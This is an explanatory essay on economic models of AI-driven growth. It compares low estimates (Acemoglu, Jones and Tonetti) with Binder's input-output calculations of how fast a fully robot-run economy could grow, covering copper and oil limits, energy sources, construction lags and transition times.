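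These thresholds are low because Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assume that tasks combine by the Cobb–Douglas formula, which multiplies them together much as the standard model multiplies capital and labour. As they explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their paper, this rules out bottlenecks, so output can keep rising without limit as some tasks become more abundant. If tasks that account for 13% of the economy become a thousand times more abundant, output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.13, or about 2.5, and if they become a million times more abundant, it rises about sixfold. Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks are important in reality, but they find that fast enough automation of further tasks could still offset them. They also warn that growth could take many decades to become explosive in an economy only just past the 13% threshold.

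Epoch AI's GATE model, which connects spending on AI chips with automation and output, also includes a feedback loop through research. But Epoch AI argues in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of the economic value lies outside research automation. A researcher's job involves much more than reasoning, so an AI able to do all of it could probably do most other jobs too, and those jobs are worth more in total. If that is right, models of automated production are the better guide to a robot boom. The philosopher Toby Ord finds that infinite output is harder to reach than recent models suggest, and that much depends on how long each trip around the feedback loop takes.

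### The low estimates

According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, leaving economic output less than 1% higher at the end of it. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, gives his estimate as 0.10 to 0.16 points, perhaps because this range refers to GDP, which also rises with extra investment. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and calculated 0.7 points instead. Acemoglu was estimating gains in an economy that still runs on human labour, so neither his estimate nor theirs shows how robots able to do every job would affect growth.

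Sytsma's best-known figure, 3.8 percentage points, is the average gap in annual growth between two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people. In "Agent World", AI can replace workers and researchers, and people can copy it as needed. Agent World grows by an average of 4–6% a year. Its GDP in 2045 is about 3.6 times that of Tool World, although a steady gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large. The averages must therefore include some simulations with extremely fast growth, and the median gap is only 2.6 points.

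Sytsma's simulations vary mainly with how much computing an AI agent needs and how much the economy invests in computing. When agents make up at least 90% of researchers, Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045. In about 2% of simulations, agents are so inefficient and computing so scarce that Tool World grows faster. Sytsma's average therefore combines modest and explosive outcomes. It also assumes that companies deploy AI safely and without major transition costs.

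Jones and Tonetti make the most detailed case for slow growth. They treat production as a set of tasks that all have to get done, and call the hardest to improve "weak links". They asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each US industry. The results suggest that machines did about 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet growth did not speed up. They then project this history forward in two ways:

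- If AI continues the pattern of US business as a whole, where machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% above its present trend.
- If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points, growth reaches about 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

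These figures are still changing. The January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti put income in 2060 at 19% above trend in the slower case. Jones raised the highest rate shown in the faster case to 13% in slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

The slower case is also closer to explosive growth than it looks. Jones and Tonetti calculate a number that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself, and growth explodes if the number is above 1. It is 0.95 for business as a whole and 2.06 for computers. By their formula, an economy at 0.95 whose population grows by 1% a year would eventually grow by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19% a year, though not until long after 2075. The number depends on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation, and correcting a small error in them could push it above 1. The evidence that growth will be slow over the next few decades is therefore stronger than the evidence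 that it will stay slow after that.

### What happens when one task stays human?

Suppose 100 people build 100 cabins a year. Each cabin takes 20 tasks of equal length, so five people work on each task. Robots then take over 19 of the tasks and can do any amount of that work at almost no cost. If the five people on the last task carry on as before, the economy still produces only 100 cabins a year.

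Few real economies are this rigid. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is 0 in the cabin example and 1 in the Cobb–Douglas formula, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If machines could do an unlimited amount of work in tasks that account for a share x of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1 / (1 − x))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

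| Share of the economy with unlimited output | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 13% | 1.06 times | 1.15 times | 1.5 times |
| 33% (all office and other mental work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At an elasticity of 1, every entry would be infinite. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, 13% of tasks could set off an explosion. At the elasticity that Jones and Tonetti use, the same 13% could raise output by at most about 6%.

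However, the table leaves out what happens to the people whose tasks the machines take over. In the cabin example, if the 95 people left with nothing to do all join the last task, the 100 people can do enough of it for 2,000 cabins a year, which is Binder's 20-fold gain. The same reasoning works for milder bottlenecks. If AI did all mental work, the formula would give a gain of about 18%, but if the office workers it replaced doubled the manual workforce, the gain would be nearly 50%. If investors then also doubled the machines, output would be about 2.4 times its original level.

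A twentyfold increase over ten years is annual growth of 35%. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people got better at the last task, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. A task that always needs people could therefore allow a decade of explosive growth before ending it. But Binder's argument is weaker if many tasks stay human, because each would then gain fewer workers. If half the tasks in the example still needed people, output could only double, and growth over ten years would be about 7% a year. Workers would also need time to retrain, and some might never be able to do the remaining jobs. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and caring for a confused patient with dementia at night.

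Jones and Tonetti do let workers move between tasks in their projections, so Binder's point does not explain why the projected growth is slow. It is slow mainly because machines take over the remaining tasks slowly. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains will not come until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, accepts much of this logic but disputes the timing. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general work around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. The remaining weak links would be things like energy supply, which robots could help to expand, rather than human labour. The forecast depends on robots improving very quickly, as they are still at the proof-of-concept stage in factories. But if such robots do arrive around 2030, slow automation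 in the past is poor evidence about growth after that.

Other economists question whether past automation is the right guide. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that Jones and Tonetti model new ideas as improving all tasks at once, whereas companies would have strong incentives to aim research at the bottlenecks. Their model also lacks digital workers that investors could buy in growing numbers, so slow-growing human labour still holds back growth. Coey does not build a model with these features, so it is unclear how much they would change the forecasts.

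Explosive growth may not require automation to finish quickly, either. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the share of tasks that people do shrinks ever more slowly and never quite reaches zero. Growth still becomes explosive once the economy can accumulate capital, while wages stagnate in the long run.

### Goods or GDP?

Even if economists knew exactly which tasks machines could do, their growth figures could still differ, because cheap goods make up little of GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies an older idea, Baumol's cost disease. When machines make one thing much cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever is still expensive, so growth depends increasingly on what is essential but hard to improve. Jones's slides give computers as an example. A phone now holds about 100 million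 times as many transistors as people could carry in the early 1970s, yet information technology makes up only a few per cent of the US economy.

The Foundation for American Innovation goes further and questions whether output that nobody wants to consume adds to GDP at all. It argues that if owners spent all their income on building more machines, production would outpace consumption and profits would collapse. But GDP includes investment, so robots that build robots add to it as long as someone buys them. The objection is a better reason to doubt that private owners would keep investing most of their income for many years.

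Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which the stock of machines grows faster than consumption. Machines can build more machines without people, but consumer goods and services still need people, in the proportions of the standard model. If owners devote half the capital to building more capital, and each dollar of it produces a dollar a year, the stock of machines grows at a continuous rate of 0.45 per year, or 57% annually. Consumption grows at a third of that continuous rate, or 16% annually. If machines were a poorer substitute for workers in consumer services, consumption would eventually grow only as fast as those workers became more productive, even while the number of machines doubled every 18 months.

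## What is the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could grow?

If machines did all the work and their owners reinvested everything, physical output could grow by about 80–160% a year with today's production methods, doubling every 9 to 14 months. If people consumed a large part of that output, growth would fall to about 40–80% a year. Switching to cheaper and older production methods might roughly double the maximum rate.

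These estimates come from *The AI Industrial Explosion* by Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. They apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries for fast growth, which today's economy would need several years to reach. They describe physical output, which Binder does not try to convert into GDP because prices would change too much for the conversion to be meaningful.

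### What input-output tables record

Growth models usually treat all machines and buildings as a single quantity, capital, so they can't show whether an economy makes enough steel for its machine builders or enough machines for its steelworks. An input-output table can show this because it lists what every industry buys from every other industry. For example, one entry might give the value of the electricity that aluminium smelters buy.

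The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder, his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could rearm for a war with the Soviet Union.

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and government statisticians take years to compile the results, so the newest detailed tables cover 2017. Other official data show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry owns, and how fast they wear out. Together, these sources show which inputs the makers of each product use up and what equipment they need.

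The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady growth that such recipes allow. Suppose nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade. Each industry's output then has only three uses: other industries use it up, it replaces worn-out equipment, or it becomes new equipment. If every industry grows at the same rate, output has to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx, or equivalently (I − A − D)x = gBx

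- x is the list of how much each industry produces in a year.
- A gives the inputs that each industry uses up per dollar of its output.
- D gives the equipment and buildings that each industry wears out per dollar of its yearly output.
- B gives the equipment and buildings that each industry needs to have in place per dollar of its yearly output.
- I is the identity matrix, so Ix is just x.
- g is the continuous growth rate.

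The left side of the second equation is what remains of each product after industries have covered their running needs and replaced what wore out. The right side is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. Only one value of g satisfies the equation with positive output from every industry, and that value is the von Neumann growth rate.

### A two-industry example

Imagine an economy with only two industries, one making machines and the other making materials.

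| Per dollar of yearly output | Machine industry | Materials industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up (A) | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Machines worn out (D) | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Machines in place (B) | $1.00 | $2.00 |

Suppose that the machine industry makes $100 of machines a year. It uses $40 of materials, and the materials industry also uses a fifth of its own output, so it has to make $50 of materials in total. The two industries need 100 × $1 + 50 × $2 = $200 of machines. Of the $100 of machines they make each year, $20 replaces worn-out ones and $80 is left for expansion:

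g = 80 / 200 = 0.40 per year

That is annual growth of 49%, or a doubling every 21 months.

The growth rate depends heavily on the mix of industries. If the same economy made $100 of materials instead of $50, it would need $300 of machines and wear out $30 of them a year. Only $70 would be left for expansion, so the stock of machines would grow at 0.23 per year, and $40 of materials would pile up unused.

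If both industries ran their machines for twice as many hours, they would need only $100 of machines for the same output. Wear would fall to $10 and growth would rise to 90 / 100 = 0.90 per year, more than double the original rate. If the extra use made the machines wear out twice as fast, growth would still be 0.80.

### The result for the United States

Binder solved the same problem for the 398 industries with complete data in the 2017 tables, and added robots and computing as two more. The 398 industries own about $27 trillion of equipment and buildings. Binder raised this to $34 trillion to cover the public roads, water systems and power utilities they depend on. In the model, robots and computers replace all workers, but production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. A robot with a $30,000 body does the work of about four full-time employees, so replacing a dollar of yearly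 manual wages takes about 10 cents of robot. Replacing a dollar of yearly wages, manual or not, also takes about 5 cents of data centre.

The table gives continuous growth rates per year, with annual growth in brackets. Each row adds one element to the row above it.

| Element added | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock shifts | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (84%) | 0.85 (134%) | 1.38 (297%) |
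| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (75%) | 0.79 (120%) | 1.26 (253%) |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.51 (67%) | 0.70 (101%) | 1.20 (232%) |
| Construction and delivery times | 0.45 (57%) | 0.59 (80%) | 0.95 (159%) |
| Household consumption | 0.23 (26%) | 0.32 (38%) | 0.57 (77%) |

The middle column assumes that every plant works day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with normal stops for maintenance and tool changes. The last column assumes no stops. Binder expects an economy run by robots to fall between the two, which gives the range of 0.59 to 0.95 per year for an economy that reinvests everything.

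The lower half of that range looks more realistic, because some equipment has to cool down and cutting tools wear out however quickly robots replace them. The data for mining also seem flawed. Binder uses miners' average working week of 46 hours to estimate how much longer mining equipment could run, but most oil wells already pump day and night. This may be why more expensive mining slows growth so little in the last column.

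Robots and computers cost little compared with everything else the economy has to build. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output. Binder later wrote that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would not significantly affect growth. But Binder's figures for round-the-clock shifts show that such an increase would cut growth from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, or from 120% to 58% annually. Growth of 58% would still be extraordinary, but the cost of robots matters if it stays high.

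In an economy growing at the maximum rate, construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Metals would also grow in importance, while shops, restaurants and most other services would nearly disappear from the calculation because they don't help to make machines.

The result does not depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation, at current operating hours, for 18 rich countries. The rates for Britain and Ireland were implausibly high because of problems with their data. The others ranged from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. China matters more for robot production than any of these countries, but Binder could not find reliable figures for it. Binder expects its rate to be somewhat higher because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

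### How much would people consume?

The last row of the table, which comes from the Ramsey model, is the most open to choice. In that model, an imaginary planner weighs consuming more now against growing faster and consuming more later. The planner's preferred growth rate is the difference between the maximum rate and the rate at which the planner discounts the future, divided by a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

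Most estimates put that number between 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists found an average of 1.35. With no discounting, a value of 1.35 would reduce the maximum from 0.59 per year to 0.44, or 55% annual growth, and a value of 2 would reduce it to about 0.30, or 34%. Binder's figure of 0.32 is therefore towards the cautious end.

Real economies have no such planner, though. Binder expects the countries and companies that own the machines to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. That could happen, but it depends on politics and business strategy, so input-output tables can't show whether it will. Fast growth requires a very large increase in investment as well as automation. If people went on consuming about four-fifths of output, as Americans do now, a fully automated economy with a maximum rate of 0.59 per year would grow by only around 13% a year.

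### The cost of waiting for factories

A half-built factory ties up steel, machines and robots that produce nothing. At an interest rate of 5%, waiting two years adds about 10% to the effective cost of a factory. In an economy growing at 0.8 per year, the same delay would add far more, because the economy would become five times as large in those two years.

Binder uses a simple formula to show how such delays affect growth. Suppose that each dollar of capital produces q dollars of new capital a year, but the new capital starts working only after a construction lag. The capital that starts working today comes from an earlier time when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−g × lag), so

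g = q × e^(−g × lag)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation, so we find it by trial and error. With q = 0.79 and a lag of half a year, a first guess of g = 0.79 makes the right-hand side 0.53. Putting 0.53 back in gives 0.61, putting 0.61 in gives 0.58, and the answer settles at 0.59. The half-year lag reduces annual growth from 120% to 80%. When Binder applied the same lag to everything in the full model, the answer was 0.58, so the simple formula works well.

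Binder thinks that robot crews working day and night could finish a factory in three to six months. The average lag between committing materials and opening the factory is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually until the factory opens. The main estimate assumes an average lag of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, equivalent to taking a year to build each factory. This is reasonable, given how quickly Chinese companies already build.

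Growth would still be fast with much longer delays. With an average lag of two years for buildings, the growth rate would be 0.48 per year, or 62% annually, before allowing for more expensive mining.

Construction delays limit growth more as capital becomes more productive. If each dollar of capital became twice as productive, raising q from 0.79 to 1.58, growth with a half-year lag would rise from 0.59 to only 0.97 per year. At very high growth rates, building factories faster raises growth more than making them more productive.

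### Would metals run out?

A growing economy has to mine poorer and deeper deposits, which takes more equipment per tonne of metal. Copper is the biggest concern because the economy uses so much of it. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's machines, buildings and power lines would take about another 800 million tonnes.

Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and now contains about 0.5%. Binder estimates that by the time the economy had doubled, the ore being mined would contain 0.37% copper, and mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper as they do today. In an economy five times today's size, the ore would contain 0.25% and mines would need twice as much equipment per tonne as today. In an economy ten times today's size, the ore would contain about 0.15% and mines would need about 3.3 times as much.

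Beyond that, costs could rise abruptly. In rock containing less than about 0.1% copper, most of the copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary minerals rather than in separate grains that mills can sort out. Extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. There may not be enough copper to get that far. An economy ten times as large, using copper as we do now, would need about 7 billion tonnes more, but estimates of the total resource, including undiscovered deposits, are only 5 to 6 billion tonnes.

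Manufacturers would have to replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is far more abundant. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large. The extra bulk would be inconvenient in a robot's wrist but acceptable in most factories.

Nickel has few rich deposits, so its costs would rise even faster. Mines would need 1.5 times as much equipment per tonne in an economy twice today's size, and four times as much in one ten times as large. One region of the Pacific seabed holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the reserves on land, but by 2025 no company had mined the deep sea commercially. Iron, which matters most for machines and buildings, is abundant, so its mines would need only 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne even in an economy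 ten times as large.

The table shows how the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 per year if each type of extraction needed more equipment per unit of output. The figures assume round-the-clock shifts and no construction lags.

| Equipment needed, compared with today | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | Iron and other metal ores | Oil and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
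| 5 times | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 10 times | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 20 times | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Metal mining is such a small part of the economy that owners could devote several times as much equipment to it without slowing growth much. The long wait for new mines is a bigger problem. At 0.59 per year, the economy would grow about tenfold in the four years it can take to plan and build a mine, so private mining companies would be betting heavily on the boom continuing.

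### Fuel and electricity

Oil is a much tighter limit than any metal. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of machines and buildings would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, including the fuel that vehicles and factories burn in the process. Expanding it fivefold would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, which is more than is left. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, the stock would grow fivefold in less than three years.

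Natural gas would last longer, becoming a serious constraint only when the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last longer still. A reader pointed out that companies already turn coal and gas into oil commercially. Binder agreed that substitutes exist and said the limit applies only to present production methods. But burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate, so a fast-growing economy would probably have to run mostly on electricity from other sources.

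Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants need a lot of capital for the energy they supply, so switching to them would slow growth. Binder modelled economies that each get all their electricity from one source, at the costs forecast for 2030 and without construction lags:

| Energy supply | Maximum growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 per year | 11 months |
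| Solar power without batteries | 0.68 per year | 12 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the equipment | 0.58 per year | 14 months |
| Nuclear power | 0.50 per year | 17 months |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries | 0.45 per year | 18 months |

Another reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. More batteries would lower the solar figure further. A mix of sources could need less storage than solar alone, but it would need more power lines, which the model leaves out.

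These results suggest that Binder's main estimate is too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. The estimate accounts for more expensive energy by doubling the equipment that mines and oil fields need, which reduces growth only to 0.70 per year. Solar power without batteries would allow about the same rate, but it can't run factories at night. With the same construction lags as the main estimate, the formula above would give about 0.40 per year for solar power with batteries and 0.44 for nuclear power. The doubling times would be about 21 and 19 months, which is consistent with Binder's later statement that an electric economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

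If people in such an economy also consumed as much as in the last row of the main table, growth would be between 20% and 30% a year, below the usual threshold for explosive growth. However, solar panels and batteries have been getting cheaper for a long time.

### Faster growth with existing technology

All the estimates so far assume that factories make things as American factories did in 2017, when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates that the economy could grow at between 1 and 2 per year (170% to 640% annually), doubling every four to eight months, if owners chose methods that suited cheap robots and scarce machines. The calculation uses only methods that companies have already used or could use without a technological breakthrough.

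| Production methods | Growth rate | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods with very fast construction | 0.68 per year | 97% | 12 months |
| Without anything that only human workers need | 0.88 per year | 141% | 9 months |
| Also with better management, short-lived equipment and more robots per machine | 1.28–1.41 per year | 260–310% | 6 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, without human needs | 1.12 per year | 206% | 7 months |
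| Older methods for all comparable goods, with better management and short-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 per year | 440–530% | 5 months |

Binder is most confident about removing what only human workers need. Factories without people don't need office blocks, canteens, payroll departments or drivers' cabs. Removing these raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 per year, with most of the savings coming from offices.

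Short-lived equipment could also speed up growth. Companies now buy durable machines because frequent replacement tends to cost more than borrowing money for longer. If the economy doubled every year, a machine that lasted 30 years would wear out when the economy was about a billion times larger than when the machine was built. It would do almost all its work when its output was negligible relative to the economy, so owners would do better with cheaper machines that wore out sooner.

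Nobody knows how much cheaper such machines could be. Binder's upper estimates use limits that the AI model Claude suggested for each type of equipment, based on which components engineers could make lighter or less durable. No measurements support these limits.

An automated economy could also grow faster by returning to older production methods. The von Neumann growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 because manufacturers have replaced workers with machinery. This made each worker more productive, but it also increased the amount of machinery needed for each dollar of output. If robots made labour cheap, a 1947-style steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment could be a better investment than a modern mill with five workers and far more machinery.

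Binder found 97 industries whose products were similar enough to compare with those in at least some of the older tables. For each industry, a computer program then chose the best methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. The comparison is most reliable for goods such as electricity and aluminium, which statisticians measure in physical units. For many kinds of machinery, Binder had to compare inflation-adjusted sales, which are a poor guide to whether an older machine could do the same job.

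The lower half of the range from 1 to 2 per year is therefore easier to defend. A rate of 1.12 requires only the more reliable comparisons and the removal of things provided for human workers, while rates near 2 require several uncertain gains to work together. All these figures also depend on AI eliminating permit delays and builders matching the fastest construction times on record. Binder did not recalculate the effects of depletion or an all-electric supply. If people consumed the same share of output as in the main estimate, the range would fall to roughly 0.55 to 1.2 per year, or 70% to 230% annually.

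Going much beyond 2 per year would take new technology, such as the thin plastic solar panels in the fourth part of Binder's series.

### How reliable is the method?

The method measures physical growth in dollars, but the level of prices does not affect the answer. If materials doubled in price in the two-industry example, the materials industry would sell $100 of output instead of $50. It would still need the same machines, and growth would still be 80 / 200 = 0.40 per year. The method does assume that a dollar buys the same thing for every customer, but a dollar of "machinery" could mean a simple pump for one industry and part of a precision lathe for another.

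Dividing the economy into more industries reduces this problem. It also raises the US growth rate, before counting the cost of robots, from 0.54 per year with 45 industries to 0.61 with 398. But the official data on equipment cover only about 70 broad groups, so Binder had to assume that every industry within a group needs the same amount of equipment per dollar of output. The model therefore can't show a shortage of one specialised product, such as precision gears or the most advanced chips. The calculation also treats the many electronics that the United States imports as if American plants had made them by American methods.

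Existing factories may be a misleading guide to new ones. Official statistics reduce the value of equipment as it ages, so a machine that still works almost as well as when it was new might count for half its original price. In an economy that doubles every year, most machines would be nearly new and valued at close to full price. Each dollar of output would then require more capital than the averages suggest, and growth would be slower. However, new factories are often better than old ones, which would speed up growth. Among American factories in the same industry, the most productive tenth make at least 50% more than the average from the same inputs. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

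The main estimate could easily be too low after the first few doublings, because fixed recipes leave out improvements in technology. But it also assumes perfect coordination, with every industry expanding at exactly the right pace. In the two-industry example, making too much of one product reduced growth by more than 40%. Excellent AI planning might avoid many such mistakes, but governments and rival companies would still have their own plans. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the estimate is the maximum growth rate with the same methods, and it doesn't show that an economy would come close to that rate.

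The largest assumption is that machines can already do all the necessary work. That work is mainly construction, manufacturing, mining and utilities, so robots don't need to be able to replace lawyers or babysitters. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and this is largely true of Jones and Tonetti.

Trammell's *What (and how far off) is self-replicating capital?* uses similar tables to measure how far production is from that point. It follows a dollar spent on a product back through its suppliers, their suppliers and so on, and adds up how much goes to owners of capital. In the two-industry example, each dollar spent on machines leads to 50 cents of spending on materials. If capital owners receive 30 cents of every dollar the machine industry earns and 20 cents of every dollar the materials industry earns, their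 total share is 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 40%. If no part of the supply chain needed workers, the share would be 100%, ignoring taxes.

For American computers and electronics, capital's actual share is also about 40%, and it has barely changed over time. Trammell concludes that we are still far from a machine that can be made without human workers. This share reflects how much of the supply chain still depends on people, but it may give little warning of change. Tasks become cheap once machines take them over, so workers' share can remain high even when few tasks are left for them. Capital's share could therefore stay near 40% for years, then rise quickly once robots could do the remaining tasks.

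## How long would today's economy take to reach such rates?

If robots became able to do all industrial work, the US economy would take about 4.3 years to double its physical output and another 2.3 years to double it again. Annual growth would be about 17% during the first doubling and 35% during the second, far below the maximum rate. Binder calculated these figures by modelling how American industry, as it was in 2017, could turn into an economy that reproduces itself.

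The delay arises because today's economy doesn't produce the mix of goods that such growth requires. Machinery's share of output alone would have to rise from about 1% to 17%. Even if machinery makers doubled their output every six months while every other industry's output stayed constant, they would need about two years to reach that share.

### A small automated sector in a large economy

Binder starts with a simple model. Suppose investors set up a separate automated sector, where robots build machines, mines and power stations for one another. The sector reinvests everything it produces, so its capital K grows at a continuous rate g. Investors also add a fixed fraction f of the existing economy's GDP, Y, every year:

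dK/dt = gK + fY

If Y stays constant and the automated sector starts from nothing, then after t years

K = (fY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If it takes c dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, this happens when K = cY, so the doubling time is

T = (1 / g) × ln(1 + gc / f)

The table shows the result if capital is worth three years of output.

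| Growth rate of the automated sector | 13% of GDP invested | 1% of GDP invested | 0.1% of GDP invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per year | 6.9 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| 0.6 per year | 4.5 years | 8.7 years | 12.5 years |
| 1.2 per year | 2.8 years | 4.9 years | 6.8 years |

Binder's own figures are about five years if 13% of GDP goes into robot production and about twelve years if 0.1% does. Americans now spend 13% of GDP on buildings, equipment and housing. That share is a rough upper limit because the rest of the economy makes little that a robot factory could use. The lower share is only about $30 billion a year.

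The amount invested matters so little because of compounding. An automated sector that starts at a tenth of the size needs only 3.3 extra doublings to reach any given size. At 0.6 per year each doubling takes 14 months, so the delay is less than four years. The growth rate matters much more, because it affects every doubling. Halving it to 0.3 per year delays the first doubling of total output by as much as cutting investment from 13% of GDP to 3%.

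Growth in the whole economy would also look modest at first. With g at 0.6 and 13% of GDP invested, total output would grow by about 6% in the first year, 10% in the second, 17% in the third, 26% in the fourth and 38% in the fifth. The automated sector would grow by more than 80% a year throughout, but for the first two or three years it would be too small to show up clearly in national totals.

The formula's ratio of three makes the doubling come about a year too late. That ratio implies that each dollar of capital produces 33 cents a year, but a sector growing at 0.6 per year has to produce at least 60 cents. However, the model also assumes that investors can spend 13% of GDP on whatever the automated sector needs. In practice, the small size of the machinery industry would soon limit what they could buy.

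### How fast each industry could grow

To include such limits, Binder divided the US economy into 71 industries, because the 398-industry version takes too long to solve. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and people must still receive as much of every product as they consume now. After industries have also covered their running needs and replaced worn-out equipment, whatever remains can go into growth.

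The planner's final goal matters very little. Whether the aim is to maximise electricity or shoes, the quickest way to reach a distant target is to expand the machine-making industries first and switch to the final product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because on a long journey it is worth driving out of your way to reach a motorway.

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy makes so little of them compared with what it needs for rapid growth. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the industries that matter most for growth. They are already a large part of the economy, so there is less room to expand them by redirecting resources from elsewhere, and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything else needs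 energy.

| Assumption | Maximum growth rate | Utilities double after | Quadruple after | Reach eight times after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's operating hours | 0.57 per year | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computing at cost, today's hours | 0.53 per year | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Robots and computing at cost, round-the-clock shifts | 0.71 per year | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

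In the last row, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached the best mix of industries, and utilities are growing at close to the maximum rate.

Running plants day and night shortens the time by almost two years, whereas the cost of robots and computing hardly affects it. For electricity, part of this saving probably comes from existing power stations. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses official data in which American utilities run at 73% of capacity, so running them at full capacity would raise output by 37% without any new construction. But much of the spare capacity is needed to meet peaks in demand, so using all of it would leave the grid with little in reserve.

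These times assume that a new factory or power station starts working as soon as someone pays for it. The next table adds a construction lag and limits the savings rate. All figures assume round-the-clock shifts.

| Share of output saved | First doubling, no lag | First doubling, half-year lag | First doubling, one-year lag | Second doubling, half-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years | 1.9 years |
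| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |

Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the machine-making industries can't expand any faster. A half-year construction lag adds about 1.7 years to the first doubling when half of output is saved, because the economy has to build the factories that make machines before it can build much else, and each step has to wait for the one before.

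Binder thinks an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic for robot crews working day and night. That may be too short for the first power stations. Binder's later estimates of lags, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), include the time a product takes to make but not the time customers spend in a queue. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years for one. The queue would shrink as transformer makers expanded, so it may not limit growth in the long run, but the first investors would still have to wait. A model with only 71 industries can't show a shortage of transformers.

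Two other simplifications have opposite effects on the estimate. The real transition could start later than the model assumes, because investors might take a while to recognise the opportunity and robot crews might build slowly at first. But by the time robots could do all the work, the economy would probably already be making more machines and fewer consumer goods than it did in 2017, which would shorten the transition.

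### Why reusing old factories saves so little time

American businesses, households and governments own roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, some of which they could turn into robot factories, as Tesla did at Fremont. Binder tested how much this would help by letting the planner scrap any building or machine and use part of its value for new ones. Utilities doubled only a few months sooner, even when the planner could recover an unrealistically large part of that value.

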